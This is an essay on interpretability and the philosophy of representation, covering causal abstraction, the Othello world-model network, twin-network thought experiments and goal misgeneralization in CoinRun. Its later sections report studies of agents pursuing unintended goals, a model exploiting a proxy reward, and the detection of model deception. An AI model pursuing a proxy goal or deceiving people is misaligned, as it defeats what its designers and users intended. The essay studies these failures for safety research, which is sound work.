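Researchers often want to know whether a network works by a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the example of a task that psychologists have set for children and chimpanzees. The subject is given two pairs of things, say two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. A natural algorithm has three steps:

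1. Set B₁ to 1 if the first two items match, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if the last two items match, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ equals B₂, and "no" otherwise.

The following network, simplified from one of theirs, does the same task when each of its four inputs is 0 or 1:

p = max(0, x₁ − x₂), q = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

r = max(0, x₃ − x₄), s = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

y = max(0, p + q − r − s) + max(0, r + s − p − q)

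The answer is "yes" if y is 0. No unit holds B₁, but p and q are equal exactly when the first two items match, which suggests that the pair plays the part of B₁. We can test this with an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input but replace p and q with their values from a second input. Then we run the algorithm on the first input but give B₁ its value from the second. If the network and the algorithm give the same answer, the hypothesis passes this test.

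| First input | Second input | Network's answer before the swap | p, q after the swap | y after the swap | Network's answer after the swap | Algorithm's answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | yes | 0, 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | yes | 1, 0 | 1 | no | no |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | no | 0, 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | yes | 0, 0 | 1 | no | no |

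The network and the algorithm give the same answer in all four rows, and they would for every other pair of inputs. The share of swaps on which they agree is called the interchange-intervention accuracy, and here it is 100%.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping translates the network's states into the algorithm's states and its interventions into the algorithm's interventions, so that

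translation of (network run with an intervention) = algorithm run with the translated intervention

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In networks that had learned the matching task, Geiger and other colleagues found no group of units that played the role of B₁. They did find a match after rotating the axes of a layer, so that they were looking at directions instead of single units. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow such a translation before the mapping, and say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the translated network.

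### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, with Black moving first. Every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on records of games, solely to predict the next square. Each record was a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, with no mention of colors, rules or a board.

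They trained one version on 80% of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing, and another on 20 million synthetic games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. The synthetic version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the model had memorized games, they trained it again without any games that opened at C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had not trained on was still only 0.02%.

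Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate for each kind of probe across the network's eight layers.

| Kind of probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on synthetic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

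A nonlinear probe could recover the board almost perfectly from the network trained on synthetic games. (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported a linear representation in the same network.) But a probe might pick up information that the network never uses. So Li and colleagues chose a square and gradually altered the activations until the probe's output showed a disc of the other color there. They did this in one layer and every layer after it, because the later layers would otherwise have restored the original board. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, and the network's predictions shifted toward the moves that were legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation helps control what the network does.

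### The same weights from different games

Suppose a second Othello club reverses the colors of the four starting discs and lets White move first. Its games are the same as the first club's with black and white swapped. The records list only squares, so the two clubs could produce identical records. If researchers at each club start with the same weights and train on the same records in the same order, the arithmetic will be the same at every step, and so will the final networks.

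In these networks, the same internal state correlates with a black disc on E6 at the first club and a white one at the second. On the causal-informational approach, the state therefore represents a black disc in one network and a white disc in the other. Yet researchers at the two clubs will train the same probe, with two of its labels swapped. When one group flips E6 from white to black, the other will make the same changes to the same numbers but describe them as flipping E6 from black to white. The predicted moves will also be the same.

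The two networks are like Oscar and his twin, but the case is more realistic because anyone can copy a file of weights. The intervention is good evidence that the network has a vehicle that varies with the state of E6 and that later layers use. It doesn't favor "black" over "white", because swapping the labels would change nothing in the experiment.

Similar structure doesn't settle the label either. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), earlier work takes a world model to be a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure (a homomorphism). The network's states map onto both clubs' boards in this way. In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Landau and Keren make a related objection to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that the internal states of large models come to resemble one another because all the models are approximating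 one reality. They reply that even if two models organize their inputs alike, that doesn't settle what any state is about. They rely on what Fodor called the disjunction problem, which also arose for the bird that avoids both monarchs and viceroys. We can't tell from correlation alone which condition a state represents.

The program that generated the Othello network's synthetic games needed only the rules, so no black disc lay on any physical board. The label "black disc on E6" is at best shorthand for a position in an abstract game. If thoughts about such a position are like thoughts about zero, which Chalmers does not count as Twin-Earthable, then much of the network's content may be narrow after all. This argument applies only to networks trained on games and other formal systems, because a language model's training text is mostly about things like lakes and bridges.

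### Where the label comes from

Geiger and colleagues take the content of inputs and outputs for granted and use causal role to explain how the states in between get their content. If x₃ and x₄ represent two faces, then r and s together represent whether the faces have the same expression. The pair carries information about this, the network uses that information to answer, and the pair can misrepresent the faces, as when an experimenter swaps in values from another input and the network gives the wrong answer.

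But if x₃ and x₄ represent arrows, the same pair represents whether the arrows point the same way. Once we know what the inputs represent, we can use causal role to work out what the intermediate states represent, but causal role doesn't determine what the inputs represent. Separating these questions is reasonable, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that they are setting aside a difficult one. The broad part of a label therefore comes from what the inputs represent, and interventions on the network's internal states can't test it.

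Whether a network makes an error also depends on which algorithm we choose to describe it. Suppose a trained network follows the matching algorithm except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as matching. It misrepresents that pair if we describe it with the matching algorithm, but a more complicated algorithm with the exception built in describes it perfectly and contains no mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm might still explain more, for example if the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. If so, whether the state is wrong depends partly on something beyond the network's present workings, as it did for the controller from Twin Earth.

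### An algorithm for every network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) makes it doubtful that the interventions settle even what the vehicle is, as they have so far seemed to. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if researchers may use any mapping between activations and an algorithm's variables, then under fairly weak assumptions every network implements every algorithm. As Geiger and colleagues summarize the assumptions, the network must give the right answers, be large enough to hold the algorithm, and have layers that lose roughly no information.

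Sutter and colleagues also repeated earlier experiments on the matching task, with flexible nonlinear mappings in place of rotations, and found over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy in networks with random weights. They then tested the Pythia language models on a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% for models with random weights. The smallest trained Pythia models can't do this task, but a mapping could still match them to an algorithm that does. As training went on, simpler mappings were enough.

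A perfect score for a network that has learned nothing must be due to the mapping. Allowing only linear mappings prevents this, but a linear mapping will miss any information that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be, which is the dilemma in their title.

The Othello probe was nonlinear too, but there is better evidence that it found something in the network. The probe was fairly simple, and its error rate was about 25% on an untrained network and under 2% on a trained one. This difference doesn't prove that the network uses a board, though the interventions add support. Researchers who report only a high score for a flexible mapping leave out the important comparison with an untrained network.

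Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They think that any translation that allows full control of a network is enough for implementation in a minimal sense, although many of the resulting claims explain little. One of their examples is a circuit that works out whether the first pair matches but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of it holds a value for the second pair. We can still translate it into the three-step algorithm, since its final answer and its value for the first pair together determine whether the second pair matches. But to make the circuit act as if the first pair matched, we have to overwrite one number and also replace the rule by which it computes the final answer. It is reasonable to object that this circuit doesn't work by the three-step algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues take the objection to be about what makes a good explanation,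 which depends largely on whether it predicts new cases.

They also mention the option of letting an independent theory of content rule out the odd mappings. A theory based only on correlation would not rule them out. An untrained Othello network's activations still carry much of the information in the list of moves, and the moves determine the board position, so some complicated function of the activations may correlate perfectly with what is on E6. We would need to add that the network uses the internal state because of this correlation, and nothing has happened to an untrained network that could make this true.

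### Training as a structuring cause

Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes fits trained networks well. The list of moves triggers the Othello network's prediction. Training is the structuring cause, because it explains why a state that varies with E6 affects which moves the network predicts. The training program changed the weights in whatever way reduced errors, and a state that varied with E6 reduced errors because the color of the disc there often determined which moves were legal.

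Landau and Keren recommend a history-based account of this kind, though they don't call training a structuring cause. Language models did not evolve, so an account of their content needs a theory like Shea's, which doesn't rely on natural selection alone. Landau and Keren say content also depends on what later parts of the system do with a state, so researchers have to trace the mechanism as well as the history.

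On this reading, content depends on history. If a random number generator produced the weights of the trained Othello network, every probe and intervention would give the same results, but no state would have acquired the function of tracking E6. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts a similar verdict about Swampman, who has no settled content until he has interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results. A network with frozen weights doesn't learn, so by this standard the accidental network might never represent anything. An ordinary copy of the trained network is different because its weights came from training.

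Researchers can test such cases by retraining the network from the same initial weights with one fact about the games changed. If trapped discs kept their color, different moves would be legal, so the game records and the trained weights would differ. If the discs were red and blue, the records and the weights would stay the same, because facts about the world shape a network only by affecting its training data.

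The objection that learning is also local therefore applies here in full. Each adjustment depends only on the present weights, the training program's settings and the records it is processing. The rules of Othello still belong in a good explanation, because they account in a few sentences for a pattern that runs through 20 million games. But the two clubs' networks have the same weights because the games share that pattern. The color of the first player's discs is part of each network's history but made no difference to either network, just as it made no difference to Oscar's wiring that the liquid he grew up with was H2O.

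### What to write in the log

Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to go beyond features and describe propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, or looser counterparts that don't require a mind, such as a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees. His long-term aim is thought logging, in which a program would list an AI system's judgments, goals and degrees of confidence as they occur. For a chess system, an entry might record a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen will win.

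Chalmers acknowledges that externalism makes this harder and suggests three responses. One is to give the interpreter facts about the environment as well as the computation. If the interpreter of the Othello network knows which club the records came from, the log can include the entry "black disc on E6". He points out that it may not be obvious which facts to include, and that some may be unknown. This is a problem for a language model, whose training text comes from a vast number of writers in different surroundings.

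Another option is to log only narrow content. An entry saying that E6 holds a disc of the color that moved first is right for both clubs. Chalmers thinks that narrow descriptions usually lose little explanatory power, and they lose none for predicting the network's moves. But a visitor who reads this entry won't know what color disc to expect unless she also knows which color goes first.

The third option is to include the environment in descriptions where the interpreter knows it and use narrow descriptions elsewhere. This seems the most practical, provided the log marks which entries are narrow.

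Chalmers accepts that an account of the algorithm will often predict a system's behavior better than an account of its beliefs and goals. But he thinks the algorithm alone may be too hard for people to understand, won't explain why the system acted as it did, and may miss generalizations. These reasons for using some label apply to narrow labels as well as broad ones. Egan would presumably call both kinds a gloss.

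### Which claims need broad content?

We can test a claim about one club's network by checking whether it is equally true of the other's. If it is, the claim doesn't depend on the kind of content that differs between duplicates.

| Claim about the first club's network | Equally true of the second club's network? | What else decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read off which of three conditions E6 is in | yes | nothing |
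| Altering this state changes the predicted moves as flipping a disc would | yes | nothing |
| The network implements an algorithm that keeps track of 64 squares | yes | which mappings we allow |
| The state represents a black disc on E6 | no | where the records came from |
| There is a black disc on E6 now | not necessarily | the board itself |

Most published results in mechanistic interpretability are like the first three claims, and the broad labels that researchers attach to them are harmless if readers treat them as names. For example, researchers can harmlessly say that a direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge when their evidence is that amplifying it makes the model write about the bridge. A model trained on the same text in a world where a different bridge had that name would produce the same words.

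The distinctions that matter most to Chalmers for safety also hold across duplicates. Representing that a war has broken out differs from having war as a goal because the system uses the two states differently, and duplicates use their states in the same way. The same applies to detecting lies, where researchers look for states that work like beliefs and compare them with what the model says. If the content of such a state differs between duplicates, the content of their words presumably differs in the same way, so if the state and the words don't match in one duplicate, they don't match in the other.

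Deception is different, at least if it means intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief, the standard definition that Williams and colleagues cite. Whether the belief is false depends on the world, so studying activations alone could not show it. Researchers also need facts about the world to determine whether a model's knowledge is accurate, or which real person a plan concerns.

Explaining what an AI system does outside the computer also requires facts about its surroundings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic interpretability explains models, but only systems behave. A language model returns probabilities for the next token, and the system around it picks a token, perhaps runs a program or sends a message, and feeds the result back to the model. Suppose each club connects its network to a robot arm that places a disc of the right color on the predicted square.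 The arms make the same movements, but one puts down a black disc and the other a white one, because the clubs have filled the arms' trays with different discs. To explain why a white disc landed on F4, we need the network's weights, the moves so far and the contents of the tray. The label "white" on a state inside the network is a convenient reminder of what is in the tray.

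## Does knowing what a system represents help predict its behavior outside its training data?

Two copies of a network give the same output for the same input, whatever their states represent. But researchers often want to know what a single network will do with inputs unlike any in its training data, and a label such as "represents the coin" seems useful for predicting this. In a well-known experiment, however, a game-playing agent did not follow the coin to a new place, as it should have if one of its states represented the coin and it went wherever that state indicated.

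### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights to increase a reward. They trained it on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Only the coin gave a reward, and it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

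Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains capable in new conditions but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. An agent that got stuck or moved at random would have lost its capabilities instead.

The agent sometimes runs into the coin on its way, so its score can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that chose at random among three rightward moves. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's average reward.

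Training with more varied coin positions helps. Langosco and colleagues' agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah and colleagues' version, the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level when the training coins were placed anywhere in the last 20% of it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps explain why a little variety in the training levels may not always be enough. Suppose the agent's goal and the intended goal require different behavior in 1% of levels, and the agent gets no reward in those. Its average reward is then only 1% below the best possible, so a method that approximately maximizes the average may leave the agent unchanged. A method that searches for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward will find the problem. In simple grid worlds, training on a random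 mix of levels still produced goal misgeneralization, and methods that search for the agent's worst levels were more robust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain how a model can learn the wrong lesson from its training.

### Two laboratories with the same agent

In the training levels, everything the agent does fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that if training can't distinguish the intended goal from a very different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the different one in new situations. Knowing how an agent sees the world can help us predict its decisions, but only if we also know its goal.

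If an agent's training history determines what it represents, two agents can represent different goals and still behave identically. Suppose a second laboratory uses the same levels but gives the reward for reaching the last square, where the coin lies, so the reward arrives at the same moment as in the first laboratory. If both agents start with the same weights and make the same random choices, they end up with the same weights, as the two Othello clubs did. On a theory that ties content to what training rewarded, the first agent represents the coin as its goal and the second represents the end of the level. When someone moves the coin, both run to the end, which is a mistake only for the first agent.

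This kind of content gives us a reason to call the first agent's run a failure, but it would have led us to predict, wrongly, that the agent would go to the coin. A theory that ties content only to correlations in training doesn't do better, because the agent's states were correlated with both the coin and the end of the level. The theory doesn't settle which of the two the states represent, and the same problem arises with the bird that avoids both monarchs and viceroys.

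Training history can still be useful evidence. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how well an agent's training history predicts its choices in new situations. The agents learn to pursue one object, or two objects in successive stages, and then have to choose between two objects in the same environment. If certain histories regularly lead to certain choices, researchers could use a new agent's history to predict what it will do. But this would work because different histories usually produce different weights, and the two laboratories' histories produced the same weights.

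### Goals that we read off behavior

Shah and colleagues count a model's behavior as consistent with a goal if we can view the model as performing the corresponding task well. They took this from Dennett's idea that we can treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and they define goals without reference to history or internal representations. In the levels where the coin was moved, the agent's behavior is consistent with reaching the end of the level but not with collecting the coin.

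This describes the run correctly, but we chose the description after seeing the run. Langosco and colleagues have a more formal method with the same limitation, since it needs a path that someone has already observed. They calculate how probable the path would be if the system were pursuing some goal, and compare that with how probable it would be if the system were following fixed responses. In a simple grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while a mostly random path had a probability of about 0.07.

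A goal inferred from behavior can still tell us something new if it has consequences for situations nobody has tried. If an agent's goal is "the end of the level", that could mean the end wall or simply as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out which. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one went through all 114 times it reached the wall. Of the two goals, only "move right" correctly predicts this behavior.

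In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. They could not tell from the training whether color or shape would matter more. This result gives us some reason to expect the agent to prefer other yellow objects to red lines, but only a further test could confirm that.

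### Predicting from the mechanism

If we can read how an agent chooses its moves, we may not need to attribute a goal to it to predict its behavior. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its moves using a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests. The agent learned to cross a grid containing lava, with the lava and the goal in the same places throughout training. The tree showed that the agent had learned only to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. We can tell from these rules that the agent would have trouble if the goal were moved.

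Shah and colleagues have an even simpler example, an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It gives each flight a score,

score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and books the flight with the highest score. Alice likes cheap flights, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes flying at night, which corresponds to a = −1, b = −5 and c = −3. The assistant settles on a = 1, b = −5 and c = 2, which fit her past choices equally well. The first three rows of the table are one of those past choices, and the last two are a new choice that shows the difference.

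| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: cost 7, no stops, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 4, no stops, day | −4 | 4 |
| New: cost 9, no stops, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights favor the first of the three past flights. For the new choice, Alice would take the cheap day flight, but the assistant will book the expensive night flight. Anyone who knows the assistant's three weights can predict this booking without deciding whether the assistant misrepresents what Alice wants or has acquired a preference of its own.

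Large networks are harder to predict. Researchers can calculate what a network will do with any particular input, but they can't try every input in advance. They need a short description that also covers inputs they haven't thought of, and labels for what the network represents are one way to provide it.

### New inputs and a changed world

When someone moves the coin, the picture on the screen changes and the network enters states it didn't enter in training. An accurate account of its mechanism, or of how it tends to respond, will predict the result.

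The world can also change without changing the network's input. Suppose a laboratory reprograms CoinRun so that the coin looks the same but subtracts 10 points. The network's only input is the screen, so it will move exactly as before but score worse. Similarly, a language model whose training ended before an election may keep naming the old prime minister after a new one takes office, so the same answer becomes false. We can predict the model's words without knowing whom they refer to, but we need to know that to see that the answer is now false.

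A change can also reach a system's input without having the effect we would hope for. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know at first. In training, a second player visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced that player with one that used a wrong order. The agent's input included its past rewards, which were now negative, but it kept following the other player and losing points. The network had received information that the order was wrong, but to predict that the agent would keep following, we would have had to know how the network used that information.

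### Do labels on internal states survive new data?

CoinRun also shows how a label on an internal state can mislead. Langosco and colleagues' network had a policy that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the reward to come. During training, a high estimate meant that the coin was near, so we might have labeled the critic's output "closeness to the coin." But when the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images, the estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

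Even the label "closeness to the end wall" would not have predicted the agent's movement. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the policy took the agent through the wall every time. The critic guides the policy only during training, not during play. So a label can accurately describe what a state responds to and still predict behavior poorly if the network doesn't use that state to choose its moves.

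Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think that interpretability researchers often run into problems like this because their claims go beyond their evidence. They distinguish three levels of evidence. For example, a probe that predicts from a language model's activations whether it will refuse a request shows only a correlation. If researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often, they have shown an effect on the prompts they tested, but not necessarily on new kinds of prompts. They need still stronger evidence to show what the model would have done with one particular prompt if its activations had been different.

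In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models. About half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings, since a word like "encodes" may be a convention and not a causal claim. They also cite several studies in which results stopped holding when the data changed. In one, probes built on sparse autoencoders failed on data from a different distribution. In others, ordinary probes also failed, and corrections to a model's factual knowledge stopped working when someone rephrased the question.

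Their explanation is that the available tests often can't separate several hypotheses. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetized. Bringing a magnet near them reveals the difference. If the topic of a set of texts changes whenever their sentiment does, a method that relies on those differences can't separate a feature for sentiment from a feature for topic. Similarly, tests couldn't separate "the coin" from "the end of the level" until someone moved the coin.

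Some researchers reply that a method only needs to work on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task is evidence about others only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first task and fail on the rest. They are right, but one well-chosen experiment, such as the permeable wall, may be enough to rule out a particular rival explanation. Williams and colleagues likewise recommend that interpretability researchers study edge cases and patterns in how a network breaks down, as well as its internal parts.

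### Would the label cover a new kind of input?

Geiger and colleagues also think that claims about representation matter mainly for generalization and prediction. They say it would be hard to ask for more than a causal account if we wanted to explain only a fixed list of a network's inputs and outputs. But researchers usually see a small sample of a system's behavior and want to know what it will do with other inputs or after more training. They also often can't say exactly what the system's task includes.

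Their example is a child who can do the matching task with shapes and faces. If some state in the child represents sameness in general, she should also be able to do the task with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she fails, we should conclude that the state represented sameness at most within some limited domain. Similarly, Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who had located the variables a language model was using could better predict how it would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

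The small matching network from the previous section shows how such a label can fail. For inputs of 0 and 1, its units r and s together seemed to represent whether the last two items match. But they also fit the label "how far apart the last two items are", because any two of these inputs are either equal or 1 apart. Suppose we add a third kind of item and code it as 2.

| Inputs | Difference in first pair | Difference in second pair | Network's answer | Correct answer |
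|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 2 | no | yes |

In the last row, both pairs are mismatched, so the answer should be "yes", but the network answers "no" because the pairs differ by different amounts. Its interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% for inputs of 0 and 1 did not reveal this error. The label "how far apart" correctly predicts all five answers.

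Geiger and colleagues conclude that knowing a state's causal role on familiar inputs isn't enough to predict a network's behavior on new ones. The network must also take in the new inputs in a way that lets the same algorithm apply to them, and we need to know how the network learns to judge whether it will. Their argument gives a good reason to care whether a state represents sameness or distance, but less reason to care what the items are, since the network would make the same mistake whether the inputs stood for shapes, faces or arrows.

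### When a label deserves the credit

We should credit a label for predicting a network's behavior in new conditions if we made the prediction in advance and a rival label that fits the training equally well leads to a different prediction that turns out to be wrong. The prediction should also be more accurate than one made without a label. Armstrong and colleagues' figure of 59.13% is weak support for "its goal is the coin" because the simple program achieved 55.50%.

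*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a label that may meet this standard. The paper measures how far a model has internalized a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want, which the model can exploit. Across copies saved at different stages of training, this measure tracked misaligned behavior outside the training domain. The result is promising, but the measure and the misaligned behavior might both have increased as training went on. It would be more convincing if the measure could also distinguish between models with the same amount of training.

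Armstrong and colleagues used rival labels to correct their CoinRun agent. Their program used images from the new levels, without any rewards, to construct two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between two pictures, one for each goal. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A version that pursued both goals without asking anyone got it in 65.42%. The lead author works for the company that owns the method, so an independent test would be useful. The person's choice affected the agent's movements only through the changes that further training made to its weights.

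The description "its goal is the coin" now predicts fairly well where this agent will go. But a copy of the agent would also run to an identical picture that stood for a worthless token in another game. So the prediction depends on what the coin looks like. What the picture stands for helps determine whether reaching it is a success. The word "coin" is still useful to someone who can't see the screen. If she knows only that the coin is on the upper platform, she can predict that the agent will try to get there, as long as coins look as they did in training.
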